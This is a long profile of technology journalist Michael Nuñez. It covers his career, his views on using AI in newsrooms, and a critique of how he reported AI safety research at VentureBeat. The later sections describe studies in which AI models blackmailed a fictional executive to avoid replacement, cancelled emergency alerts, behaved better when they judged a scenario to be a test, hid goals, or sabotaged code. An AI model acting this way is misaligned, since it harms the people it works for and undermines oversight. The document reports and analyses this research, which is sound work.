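# Michael Nuñez's AI journalism at VentureBeat: recurring themes and stated views

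## Who Michael Nuñez is and how his views can be studied

Michael Nuñez is an American technology journalist. From early 2023 until 2026 he was editorial director of VentureBeat, a trade publication that covers artificial intelligence for business readers. He wrote there about frontier labs (companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and about the businesses that sell and use the labs' products. His best-known earlier work is a 2016 investigation of Facebook.

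Nuñez has left VentureBeat. Roush (2026), in *VentureBeat editorial director departs*, reported his departure on 4 September without giving a reason or naming a new employer. HumanX's conference biography, *Michael Nunez*, still gives his old title. His VentureBeat work is therefore complete and spans about three and a half years, starting within months of ChatGPT's release.

### Career

Nuñez studied at the University of Missouri and wrote for Time Out in Hong Kong while a student. In Big Valley Marketing's *Michael Nuñez, Editorial Director at VentureBeat*, a long podcast interview from nearly two years into his VentureBeat job, he described his early career as mostly a search for anyone who would pay him to write. The search took him to Seoul, to an in-flight magazine in New York, and then to a technology beat at Newsweek's parent company. He later became technology editor of Popular Science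 and then of Gizmodo, Gawker Media's technology site.

At Gizmodo, Nuñez reported on Trending Topics, a box on Facebook that showed users which news subjects were popular. On 9 May 2016 the site published allegations by several unnamed former Facebook workers that the company had routinely kept conservative news out of the box and inserted stories that were not trending. Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, identified Nuñez as the reporter and quoted one former curator: "It was absolutely bias."

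On 10 May, within a day of the story, John Thune, the Republican who then chaired the US Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations* lists his questions about who approved the contents of the box, whether curators had manipulated it, and which stories they had removed or inserted since January 2014.

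After a two-week internal investigation, Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch (2016), replied in *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics*, calling the suppression of political content "directly contrary to our mission". The company found no evidence of systematic political bias. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, Facebook could not rule out that individual reviewers had acted from improper motives, and until July 2015 its guidance may have excluded some popular topics only because the major news organisations had not covered them. Thune concluded that the system had relied on human judgment "more than previously acknowledged".

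The Gizmodo story was right that people, and not only software, had been choosing the topics, and that Facebook had told the public too little about it. The charge of routine political suppression is harder to judge. It rested on the word of former workers, the evidence against it came from Facebook's investigation of itself, and the Senate inquiry never settled it. Nuñez later described only the better-supported part of the story to Big Valley Marketing, saying that he had exposed a news operation in which some fifteen recent graduates decided what more than 350 million English-speaking users could see.

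The episode is a useful comparison for his AI coverage because he relied on inside sources and the company disputed the story. Many of his AI stories start instead from a paper or product that a company has chosen to release.

Mashable then hired him as deputy technology editor. Talking Biz News, which covers business journalism, reported the move and quoted his new boss, Pete Pachal, on Nuñez's "distinct voice". After Mashable, he was an associate editor at Forbes.

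Nuñez left journalism during the pandemic. He told Big Valley Marketing that he had become disillusioned with it because readers could look at data, peer-reviewed studies and the agreement of leading experts and still reject all of it. He then spent about two years as senior marketing manager at Playground Global, a venture capital firm with stakes in robotics and rocket companies. His pitch to the firm's partners was that people were hungry for optimism about science and technology. The job is especially relevant to his AI coverage because promoting young technology companies may have made him readier to believe their claims or better at spotting weak ones, though his career history alone doesn't show which.

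Nuñez decided to return to journalism after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He was convinced from the first day that it would drive Silicon Valley's next wave, and he wanted to work closer to it. He already knew Matt Marshall, VentureBeat's founder, and had been giving him friendly criticism of the site's headlines and story choices. Nuñez told Big Valley Marketing that he had two offers. Another venture capital firm would have paid a lot more and taken him back to the East Coast, while VentureBeat paid less but concentrated on AI. "I need to run towards this thing, not run away from it," he recalled thinking. He started around February 2023, and Talking Biz News announced him as editorial director. Nuñez is the only source for the story of the two offers, but if it is right, he accepted lower pay because of his conviction about AI.

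### VentureBeat, its readers and its income

Marshall covered venture capital for the San Jose Mercury News before launching VentureBeat in September 2006. According to VentureBeat's *Matt Marshall*, he is both chief executive and editor-in-chief, so he is responsible for both the newsroom and the revenue.

VentureBeat describes its audience as technology leaders in mid-sized companies: IT directors, product leaders, data scientists and security staff. But *VentureBeat seeks an enterprise AI reporter* (Roush, 2026) reproduces a job advertisement from 2 October, four weeks after the news of Nuñez's departure, in which the company describes its readers as directors and vice presidents who build and deploy AI inside large companies. ("Enterprise" is the trade-press word for large organisations that buy and use software.) "Our readers are about to spend real money," the company wrote. It also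 surveys such buyers every month on subjects ranging from the reliability of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to computing infrastructure. For these readers, the cost of a new tool and the problems it causes are newsworthy. A laboratory finding about a model's behaviour probably matters to them mostly when it concerns something they are about to buy or have already installed.

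Advertising, sponsorship and events bring in much of VentureBeat's money. In *VentureBeat spins out GamesBeat, accelerates enterprise AI mission*, Marshall announced the sale of the company's video-game arm and promised "unparalleled results for our advertisers". Marshall also counted four newsletters and more than twenty events a year, and described the company as growing without relying on outside capital. The best-known event is VB Transform, a conference on the business use of AI. VentureBeat's offers to sponsors for 2024, listed on its *Sponsorships* page, include sponsored articles that appear among the daily news, a takeover of one of the site's editorial channels, speaking slots, and events that come with executives' contact details. On the same page, VentureBeat claims six million readers a month, 54% of them at management level. The business was growing when Nuñez arrived. In an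 interview excerpted in *How VentureBeat is growing events and ad revenue* (Roush, 2023), Gina Joseph, the chief strategy officer, said event sponsorship had grown about 100% that year, partly because the company had added events.

Companies pay VentureBeat to reach people who buy AI, which gives it good reason to run many product stories regardless of who is editorial director. None of this is evidence that an advertiser ever influenced a story by Nuñez.

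The October job advertisement is evidence in the other direction. VentureBeat complained in it that after a product release "everyone writes the same thing by lunchtime", and asked for a reporter who would test vendors' claims instead of repeating them. The newsroom may already have tested claims under Nuñez, or the company may have been announcing a change after he left.

### The stories he counts as his main AI work

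Nuñez keeps a public list of what he regards as his main AI stories. It has seventeen entries, all from VentureBeat, and they run from September 2024 to November 2025. Seven come from October 2025 alone, and none from his first year and a half in the job, so the list leans heavily towards what was recent when he drew it up. By subject the stories divide roughly like this:

| Subject | Number | What the stories report |
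|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4 | Two Anthropic studies of the internal workings of its model Claude; Anthropic's analysis of the values Claude expressed in 700,000 conversations; a joint warning from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about losing the ability to understand AI |
| Products, companies and business use | 7 | OpenAI's 2025 developer conference (two stories); new Microsoft tools (two); Salesforce's use of AI to write code; Google DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3, a model for biology; a supercomputer at the start-up Alembic |
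| Executives and prominent researchers | 6 | Sam Altman and Jony Ive on their planned AI device; Marc Benioff of Salesforce on Steve Jobs; the head of the AI company Writer on mismanagement at large firms; OpenAI's Noam Brown on reasoning models; Sakana AI's technology chief on being sick of the dominant model design; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face against the Anthropic chief's vision of AI |

The categories overlap, since the device story is as much about a product as about Altman and Ive. But safety research makes up about a quarter of the list under any reasonable way of sorting it.

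Nuñez also puts this coverage first, opening with three stories on Anthropic's research. Two of them are about interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. So he evidently wants to be known for this coverage. All four safety stories start from work by the frontier labs themselves.

By contrast, the ten latest stories on his VentureBeat author page in May 2026 were all about products, promotions or deals, and none reported a safety study. They included a Microsoft tool for supervising AI agents, a $110 million funding round for the customer-service company Netomi, and a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a server with no internet connection. Two of the ten followed the same news over two days, as Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive partnership and Amazon then began offering OpenAI's models.

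The ten stories on the author page come from one spring, so they cannot represent three and a half years of work. They accumulated as news came in, which makes them better evidence of what the job required week by week. Nuñez had time to think when he picked the seventeen on his list, so they are better evidence of what he values in his own work, or at least of what he expects to impress people who look him up.

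### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence about Nuñez's views on AI consists of his own statements, his articles on studies of AI risk, and his articles on products and business use.

Nuñez's own statements are the most direct evidence of his views. In a letter, an interview or a post he can express a stated view, meaning an opinion he gives as his own. These statements still need careful reading. He said on Big Valley Marketing's podcast that he had once exaggerated on a panel in the hope of being quoted, and a marketing firm's podcast may also encourage guests to be colourful. Opinions from 2023 or 2024 are old for this subject, and he may have changed his mind.

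Inferring Nuñez's views from his articles takes more guesswork. News reporters seldom write "I think", so a reader has to infer their attitudes from choices such as which studies they cover, whom they call, and how strongly they word a headline. An attitude inferred this way is an implicit stance. Much of the inference depends on framing, the choice of what to stress in a headline or opening and what to leave for later.

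Nuñez did not make all these choices alone. In November 2025 VentureBeat hired a managing editor, Karyne Levy, and wrote in *Strengthening our core* that its executive editor, Carl Franzen, "continues to drive news decision-making". So even an editorial director's byline does not prove that he picked the subject, and at many publications someone other than the writer has the final say on the headline. The company also wanted its articles, surveys, newsletters and conferences "all working from the same playbook", which makes it harder to tell his habits from the company's. Nuñez also favours using AI to help draft copy, so a single striking adjective may not have come from him.

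Deadlines also make it harder to infer Nuñez's views from his articles. A reporter who files on the day of a launch has the company's announcement, perhaps an interview with one of its executives, and little time, so the article will rely on the company's account whatever the reporter believes. One of the more useful signs of scepticism is an independent source, meaning someone who neither works for the company nor took part in the study, but finding one takes hours. If an article has none, Nuñez may have trusted the company or may just not have had time to find one.

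Comparing an article with the original study and with other coverage helps to separate these explanations. The study shows what the article added, dropped or moved to the top. If the researchers stressed that a test was artificial and the article mentions this only near the end, somebody at VentureBeat chose that order. Another outlet's story on the same study helps to establish whether the choice was unusual. If most reporters led with the same alarming figure, we learn little about Nuñez from seeing it in his opening. If only he led with it, or only he called an outside expert, the choice points to him or to VentureBeat. A colleague's story on a similar subject, or a habit that recurs across many of his articles, can help to show which.

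The comparison should also consider incentives. An admiring product story in a magazine for buyers can be explained without the author's beliefs. An alarming story is not much better evidence of those beliefs, because frightening headlines draw readers. Choices that brought neither the outlet nor the writer an obvious reward are more telling, such as a paragraph explaining why a frightening result may not carry over to ordinary use.

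The articles examined here are a non-random selection from several years of frequent publication, so counting the worried and enthusiastic ones would not show their proportions in his work as a whole. Each has a confirmed Nuñez byline, because other VentureBeat writers cover the same labs.

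## What he has said about AI in his own voice

Nearly all of Nuñez's main public statements about AI are about its place in journalism rather than AI in general. They run from April 2023, about two months after he joined VentureBeat, to 2025.

### The press-club panel and the Bloomberg story

On 25 April 2023 the San Francisco Press Club held a panel on AI and journalism at Microsoft's campus in Mountain View, California. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg moderated, and the speakers included reporters from Reuters, Wired and the French wire service AFP. Nuñez was more enthusiastic about AI than the reporters from the larger outlets. Cartwright, a local reporter, quoted him in *How will AI change news in the future?* as "convinced this is bigger than Google". Nuñez said he used AI every day to write headlines, suggest stories and tidy up his stream-of-consciousness drafts. He expected AI to produce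 its first masterpiece, perhaps a prize-winning piece of music, within a year or two.

The speakers disagreed most clearly about disclosure. Benjamin Pimentel of the San Francisco Examiner wanted a disclaimer on anything AI had generated. Nuñez compared using AI to using Photoshop on a picture, and said of labels, "I don't think our readers care, to be honest." AFP's Julie Jammot said her company wouldn't touch AI "with a six-foot pole" because it wanted readers to trust that a person had done the writing.

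His forecast for jobs that evening was much darker than his tone. India Currents' *The Ghost of AI* quotes him describing a tsunami coming for a large part of the American economy, with journalists on the beach, "the first to be swept away". Bospar, the public relations firm that sponsored the panel, recorded the same image in *Leading journalists share their views of and experiences with AI* (2023), along with his prediction that AI would be as big as the mobile wave.

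Metz then wrote about the panel for Bloomberg and, in the passages that Talking Biz News reprinted, said Nuñez's answer had surprised her. VentureBeat was using Microsoft's Bing Chat, which runs on OpenAI's technology, to help write and edit articles. It did not label "sentences and fragments" from the chatbot as long as they were true and someone had verified them independently. Nuñez thought people would argue about this for six months. "I guarantee, in two years, it's not going to matter," he said.

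Nuñez called the article "sensationalized" within days. In his 2024 interview with Big Valley Marketing, he called it a "Bloomberg takedown" that had portrayed him as a villain and almost an enemy of labour. He explained his remarks by saying he had expected San Francisco journalists to be less cynical about AI, but heard "a ton of negativity" in the green room and decided to play "the pro AI guy", hoping a quote would go viral. A remark in Futurism's *I don't think our readers care, to be totally honest* supports this account. After saying that readers didn't care, he added, "Tweet that out, if you want."

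The reprinted passages are milder than his description of the article. They include his condition that staff verify the text and his statement that he was not trying to turn press releases into articles, and they contain no accusations against him about labour. He may have been reacting partly to the headlines and posts that followed.

We shouldn't discard what he said just because he admitted exaggerating. The example he gave in 2024 was his claim that AI would touch every piece of VentureBeat's content by the end of the year. But he had made nearly the same forecast in writing a week after the panel, to his own staff, when he didn't need a viral quote.

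### The letter to staff

Nuñez sent his staff a letter about the controversy, and *How VentureBeat plans to use AI in its content* (Roush, 2023) reproduced it on 2 May. VentureBeat also published the letter as his *Letter from the editor*, so he was defending the policy to readers as well as explaining it to his reporters.

The policy was more cautious than his remarks on stage. Reporters and editors would treat AI as "a creative partner, not as a replacement for human judgment". They could use it to get past writer's block and brainstorm headlines and ledes (opening lines), which would leave more time for interviews and analysis. They could not paste in its output blindly or let it write entire stories, and human copy editors would check every article. He wanted AI to be used at every stage of a story, from pitch to publication, by the end of the year. He thought it might change journalism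 more than the internet had.

He began the letter with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who had just left Google. Nuñez wrote that Hinton had resigned because companies weren't making sure that generative AI was used ethically, and that journalism now faced the same question.

Hinton gave a different reason. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* gives a similar explanation. Hinton worried about misuse, including fake images and election manipulation, but he also feared that AI would become more intelligent than people and escape their control. Brown reported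 in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that the day after Roush posted the letter, Hinton spoke at a conference about what he saw as an "existential threat". He also left partly because of his age.

Nuñez couldn't have known about the conference speech. But Hinton had already warned in his newspaper interview of 1 May that scientists should not scale AI up further until they knew whether they could control it. Nuñez left that warning out and kept a version of the story that led neatly into newsroom ethics. He was writing in a hurry about something else, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought about Hinton's larger fear.

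In the letter, Nuñez mainly responded to people who say that AI can't match human judgment. He agreed that current systems were "narrow, biased and inconsistent — but so are humans!" He suggested that AI might even help correct human failings such as fatigue and groupthink.

That is a fair answer to anyone who would ban a tool merely because it makes mistakes. Reporters make mistakes too, so the useful comparison is between a reporter working with AI and the same reporter working without it. Nuñez gave no figures for that comparison. Even if the error rates were equal, scale would still be a problem, because reporters who use the same model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

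Suppose a hundred reporters each have a 1% chance of getting a particular fact wrong. If they work independently, on average one of them will be wrong, and the other stories will expose the mistake. If they all rely on one model that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is the same, but one time in a hundred every story is wrong and readers have no correct version to compare it with. In the speech Brown covered, Hinton made the related observation that many copies of a model can run on different machines and do exactly the same thing. The difference is smaller in real newsrooms, because reporters copy one another and a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question.

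Machine errors can also be hard to catch because, as Metz pointed out at the panel, AI often produces wrong information that sounds right. Nuñez relied on human fact-checkers to catch these errors, but they are prone to the same tiredness and bias he had just given as a reason to use AI. They might also have more to check, because he promised "more, better stories at scale".

The technology site CNET had already run into trouble using AI to write whole financial explainers. According to Engadget's *VentureBeat is the latest publication to use AI in its articles*, more than half of them needed at least minor corrections and some effectively plagiarised their sources. Futurism noted that CNET had also promised to check its facts. CNET's record shows that promising human review isn't enough, and that the success of Nuñez's policy would depend on how much time VentureBeat's editors had for each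 story. It doesn't show that his policy was unsafe, because he had ruled out whole articles by AI.

### The 2024 interview

In his 2024 interview with Big Valley Marketing, Nuñez was bolder about letting AI write than he had been in his letter, which told staff not to let it write entire stories. The host, Dave Reddy, said that many of his guests accepted AI for research and transcription but were more conservative about writing. Nuñez said he was "not at all" worried about that. He described feeding an interview into a model and having it "spit out a story" as an opportunity. He also said that reporters who didn't already use AI every day were "falling behind", and that many reporters were probably using it without admitting it.

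He was especially impatient with the wire services, whose stories he considered the most formulaic in journalism. He said it was foolish to think a person could write them faster or more accurately than "a super intelligent computer", and compared the doubters to people who had once thought no machine would beat the best chess or Go players. The comparison works better for speed than for accuracy. A chess program works with complete information about the board and a clearly defined goal, whereas a model reporting a company's results can write a polished story based on a wrong number.

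Nuñez also called AI "a great equalizer" that would help Mexican Americans like himself and other people looking for a way into journalism. He argued that those who took it up early would have an edge over their peers. He said he still firmly believed this and was perhaps "even more hardened in that view".

The argument is plausible for some people. A reporter writing in a second language, or without an experienced editor, could gain a lot from a tool that cleans up drafts. But the advantage would last only until everyone else had the tool. Nuñez said that AI had already pretty much equalised speed, and that success would now depend on original reporting: "who do you know? Can you get a good quote?" Outsiders usually have the fewest contacts, so if he is right, AI may help them write well but still leave them at a disadvantage.

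### Journalists who refuse to write with AI

In May 2025, just over two years after Nuñez had guaranteed that the argument would be over, CJR's *How We're Using AI* (2025) collected the views of journalists and news executives. Many of them used AI, but several would not let it write, including Emilia David, a senior AI reporter at VentureBeat. She used chatbots to summarise research papers, propose headlines and refine story ideas, much as Nuñez's letter had suggested. But she wouldn't use them to write even formulaic news, because she thought readers of earnings stories and sports reports also deserved to hear the news from other people. Her view directly contradicts what Nuñez had said about the wire services, and shows that not everyone at VentureBeat shared his enthusiasm.

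Others in the collection objected on different grounds. Khari Johnson of CalMatters, a news site in California, thought readers deserved to know if a reporter had used a language model to write a story. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, thought it unwise for journalists to align themselves with companies whose products are meant to replace them. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labour, objected most strongly. He wrote that AI companies had trained their models on journalists' work without consent and were shrinking the market for it. He also worried that using AI for small tasks such as headlines would dull a writer's skills.

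Nuñez has never answered these journalists by name, but his general reply is clear from his interviews. He thinks that verified text is fine wherever it came from, that readers don't mind, and that people who refuse to use AI will lose ground to those who use it. A 2023 survey gives the last point some support, with 78% of media professionals saying they had used AI to write at least one sentence in a story. The president of the San Francisco Press Club cited it in an article for PRSA, a public relations association. The survey came from Bospar, a firm the president co-founded, which had also sponsored the panel.

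His claim about readers is weaker. In *Should journalists use AI for writing?*, Simon describes research at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that found a "comfort gap" between news made mostly by AI and mostly by people. VentureBeat's readers work in technology and may be more relaxed about AI-made news than the general public, but Nuñez offered no evidence that they are. He was also wrong about how quickly the debate would end. The Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism's AI anxieties*, an interview with a Fortune journalist who works with AI, still describes AI-generated writing as "somewhat taboo".

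None of this answers Merchant's complaint about consent. Nuñez wrote in his letter that models had learned from "humanity's entire written canon", which he meant as a point in their favor.

### Optimism and misinformation in 2025

Nuñez returned to the podcast in 2025 for Big Valley Marketing's *Third Anniversary Episode*, alongside the technology journalist Fred Vogelstein. He said the debate over whether AI belonged in journalism was over. In his view, AI would replace "the tasks that were mistakenly believed to define journalism", such as transcription, summarising court documents and rewriting press releases, but not journalists themselves. He said it had no taste and couldn't win the trust of a source risking a career to expose wrongdoing. He also said that journalists who used AI would replace those who didn't.

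Even if he is right about that, some people will lose their jobs. He didn't say how many journalists the industry would need once each could do more, and his tsunami metaphor in 2023 had suggested it would need fewer. He did see one drawback for beginners. He said that writing obituaries early in his career had made him a better journalist, and he doubted that students now go through the same process.

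At the end of the episode, Reddy asked whether government regulation was needed, in a muddled question that also covered the Terminator films, fake news and whether just anyone should be able to call themselves a journalist. Nuñez called it a "huge question" and did not say whether he wanted regulation. Instead, he said AI would lead to more misinformation. It had made fake videos and entire fake news sites cheap to produce, he said, and some of the people making them worked for foreign states. He also expected AI to profile readers more closely and filter them into narrower views of the world.

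He then called AI "kind of a weapon that can be used to fix a broken industry". He said it could also be used to wreak havoc on society, "and it will, don't get me wrong". His example of a good use was a news service that would attract people tired of partisan media by promising AI-selected news without bias. He expected someone to launch a successful one within a year or two. But he also said that every AI model is biased, so by his own account the service could not keep its promise.

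Near the end, he called himself "a techno-optimist at heart" and said he believed that people would "find a solution to all of this". So his optimism allows for serious harm, but he didn't explain where the solution would come from. Vogelstein, who was also optimistic, did try to explain. He called his early faith in the internet one of the most naive things he had ever thought, and pointed out that road deaths fell only after people introduced airbags and passed seatbelt and drunk-driving laws.

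### Catastrophic risk, regulation and the labs

Nuñez did not say in any of these statements whether he thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, what governments should do about it, or which frontier labs he trusts. He has praised ChatGPT and recommended Bing Chat, but as tools for reporters. No posts from 2025 or 2026 in which he takes a position on these subjects have turned up either, though social media is hard to search thoroughly. He also appeared on a podcast in July 2024. Bospar's summary of the episode, *Following the Rising Tide of AI with VentureBeat's Michael Nuñez* (2024), lists newsroom use of AI, design software and what counts as newsworthy, but not catastrophic risk or regulation.

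The conference company HumanX calls him "a leading voice on AI ethics" in his speaker biography. Such biographies are promotional, and the ethical questions he has discussed at any length are about journalism: who checks AI's work, whether to tell readers about it, and how AI will affect the supply of reliable information. Even when he has mentioned superintelligence, he was talking about work. He spoke of it in 2024 as a computer that could write wire copy, and in 2025 as something people feared would take their jobs.

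His silence on the larger risks has ordinary explanations and shouldn't be read as a view. Most of his interviewers came from marketing and public relations and wanted to know about the media. When Reddy finally raised the fear of robots taking over, in the 2025 episode, he asked Vogelstein about it. Nuñez may also have preferred not to share his opinions on regulation and particular companies while he was reporting on them.

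## How his articles report studies of AI risk

Nuñez said little about dangerous AI in interviews, but he wrote about it regularly. On 20 June 2025, VentureBeat published his article on Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, the company's term for when an AI agent chooses harmful actions to protect itself or pursue its goal.

### The blackmail study

The researchers gave each of 16 AI models a job at a fictional company, with access to its email. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, described the set-up in *Good Models, Bad Choices*. The model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then received emails showing that the company was moving to a global strategy and would immediately replace it with an updated version. The emails also showed that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The researchers discouraged milder responses, for instance by telling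 the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds. They counted how often each model emailed the executive and threatened to reveal the affair.

Nuñez reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the threat 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Nolan (2025) gave the same five figures in Fortune, in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Three other figures in Nuñez's article are not in Fortune's or DeepLearning.AI's, so they lack the same confirmation. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers added instructions such as not to jeopardise human safety. When they asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real or a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test.

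Nuñez wrote that the gap between 55.1% and 6.5% raised "profound questions" about how AI might behave outside a test. That worry is fair, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is. But he didn't point out that 55.1% is far below 96%. If both figures come from the same version of Claude, asking it whether the situation was real prevented more than two-fifths of the threats, and the headline figure depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt.

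He also played down the effect of the safety instructions. They prevented about three-fifths of the blackmail, but the resulting 37% blackmail rate appears only in a chart caption, and the subheading above the passage on the instructions is about their failure.

In the most extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models canceled it, at rates of up to 94%. Nuñez called the scenario "highly contrived" when he introduced it, but two paragraphs later he drew a broad conclusion from the results, which he took to suggest that current AI systems lack fundamental ethical boundaries when their existence or goals are at stake.

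The headline gave the highest figure, a blackmail rate of up to 96% against executives, without mentioning that the executives were fictional. Nuñez wrote in the second paragraph that the companies were simulated. But he did not report until about three-quarters of the way through the article that the researchers had never seen this behaviour in real use and thought it unlikely with existing safeguards.

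Nuñez left out the most important caveat, which Nolan quoted near the top of the Fortune story: "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm." The researchers added that a model in a real job would usually have other options. The 96% therefore measures how a model behaves when it has almost no alternatives, and is very weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

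Nolan's headline in Fortune, published three days after Nuñez's, opened with almost the same words but added that the models' "goals or existence" were under threat. The German technology site heise online also included a condition in its headline, *Study: Large AI models resort to blackmail under "stress"*, and gave no percentage. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) was milder still. Leading with blackmail was common, but VentureBeat chose to leave out the condition. Fortune could have seen VentureBeat's headline first, so the near-identical wording is weak evidence that the two newsrooms reached it independently.

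Much of the alarm in the text came from Anthropic. Nuñez's statement that the models "didn't stumble into harmful behavior accidentally" closely follows a sentence that Nolan quoted from the researchers' report. Nuñez added the adjectives, including "disturbing", "sobering" and, twice, "chilling".

He also interviewed two of the study's researchers, while Nolan and heise interviewed no one. They were Benjamin Wright, a co-author who works at Anthropic, and Aengus Lynch, a doctoral student who had worked on the study from outside the company. When he asked about the current risk to businesses, Lynch answered "No" and explained that permission barriers stopped most systems from doing such things. Wright told him that the tests had left out safeguards such as human monitoring, which could well prevent the harm. These answers are the most reassuring passages in the article.

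But he quoted no independent source. An outsider might have argued, as DeepLearning.AI did, that it took a skilled team to provoke blackmail partly because current models are safe. That argument is weaker if permission barriers were holding most agents back, as Lynch said, because the lack of real cases then proves little about how the models would behave without them.

Nuñez passed on the researchers' advice that businesses require human approval for irreversible actions, limit agents' access to information, take care when giving them specific goals, and monitor their reasoning as they work.

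He then praised Anthropic in his own voice, writing that the company was publishing its methods voluntarily and that this openness "stands in contrast to the limited public information" from other developers about their safety testing. Anthropic deserved some credit for publishing a result in which its own model tied for worst. But Nuñez gave no evidence about what the other developers had published, and he included no comment from them on the blackmail rates he reported for their models.

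Earlier in the article, he mentioned in brackets that Anthropic's product lead, Scott White, would speak at VentureBeat's Transform conference the following week. This connection was useful for readers to know about, but he worded the note as a plug for the event and didn't say whether Anthropic was a sponsor.

### What Anthropic learned by 2026

Anthropic later traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in the model's training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think the model treated the blackmail test's prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In a related sabotage test, it misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

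If they are right, Nuñez's statement that the behaviour came from "calculated decisions" is incomplete. The models did write out calculations, but they would also do that if they were playing a character in a thriller.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models in unfamiliar situations, so its low score was partly due to practice on similar scenarios. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and seemed to carry over better to new situations.

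In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this progress but found that newer models from several companies secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud in other simulations. Lynch, whom Nuñez had introduced as an external researcher, did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

The caveat that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use is also out of date. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to make him accept code he had rejected. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 2026 on unintended actions Claude took during evaluations and the company's internal use. Nuñez's warning that safeguards would matter more as agents gained autonomy was therefore reasonable, even though the 96% figure was a poor guide to the size of the risk.

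### Five other articles from 2025

In March 2025 VentureBeat published two articles by Nuñez about Anthropic's research, one on the search for a goal that the company had deliberately hidden in a version of Claude and one on how its researchers traced the model's internal steps. His later VentureBeat articles covered the values Claude expresses (*Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*), a warning from researchers at rival labs (*OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm*), and Claude's ability to observe itself (*Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*).

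| Article | Headline's main claim | People quoted by name | First clear caveat | Closing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, hidden goal | Researchers made Claude deceptive, and the results could save us from rogue AI | Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Second paragraph: the researchers planted the goal | Tools to see through deception are arriving "before it's too late" |
| March, tracing | AI secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies | Joshua Batson, Anthropic | Four-fifths of the way down: the method captures only part of the computation | We can now see "the outlines of how these systems think" |
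| April, values | Claude has a moral code of its own | Saffron Huang, Anthropic; Batson, from another magazine | Near the end: judging values is subjective, and Claude did the sorting | The researchers call for tests of AI values in the real world |
| June, blackmail | Leading models blackmail executives at rates of up to 96% | Benjamin Wright, Anthropic; Aengus Lynch, outside collaborator | Second paragraph: simulated companies; three-quarters down: no real cases | An AI "may not hesitate to use whatever leverage it discovers" |
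| July, joint warning | Three labs fear losing the ability to understand AI | Jakub Pachocki and Bowen Baker, OpenAI, from social media | Just past halfway: unclear when the monitoring is reliable | The outcome may decide how safely humanity gets through the age of AI |
| October, self-observation | Researchers hacked Claude's brain and it noticed | Jack Lindsey, Anthropic; Dario Amodei, from an essay | Fifth paragraph: it worked about 20% of the time | Models are improving faster than our understanding of them |

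The April headline is the most misleading. The researchers filtered 700,000 conversations down to about 308,000 and sorted the values in Claude's replies into 3,307 kinds. Their main finding was that Claude mostly expressed the values Anthropic had intended, which is close to the opposite of a moral code "of its own". They attributed rare exceptions, such as "dominance" and "amorality", to users who had tricked Claude past its safeguards. They inferred all the values from patterns in Claude's replies and made no claims about its inner nature.

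The July headline put the fear of losing the ability to understand AI in quotation marks, but nobody in the article says those words. The researchers described a narrower risk. Some models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, which lets people check it for signs of bad intentions, and future training methods could end this. The headline also attributed the alarm to the labs, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the paper behind the story, includes a note that its views are those of the individual authors and not necessarily of their institutions. At other outlets, Al-Sibai's *Top AI Researchers Concerned They're Losing the Ability to Understand* took an equally alarmed tone, while Crouse's *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (2025) presented the paper as a proposal for making AI safer.

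The October study produced nearly opposite headlines. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of activity that represents a concept inside Claude, amplified it while the model was working, and asked whether Claude noticed anything. The best models detected the change about 20% of the time under ideal conditions. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic study reveals AIs can't reliably explain their own thoughts*, stressed the failures, and Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) stressed the successes. Both are defensible, because 20% is far too low to rely on but is more than lucky guessing, given that Claude consistently reported nothing unusual when the researchers had changed nothing.

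Nuñez put the more exciting result in his headline, but he gave the failure rate in the fifth paragraph. He also included Lindsey's blunt advice not to trust models when they describe their own reasoning.

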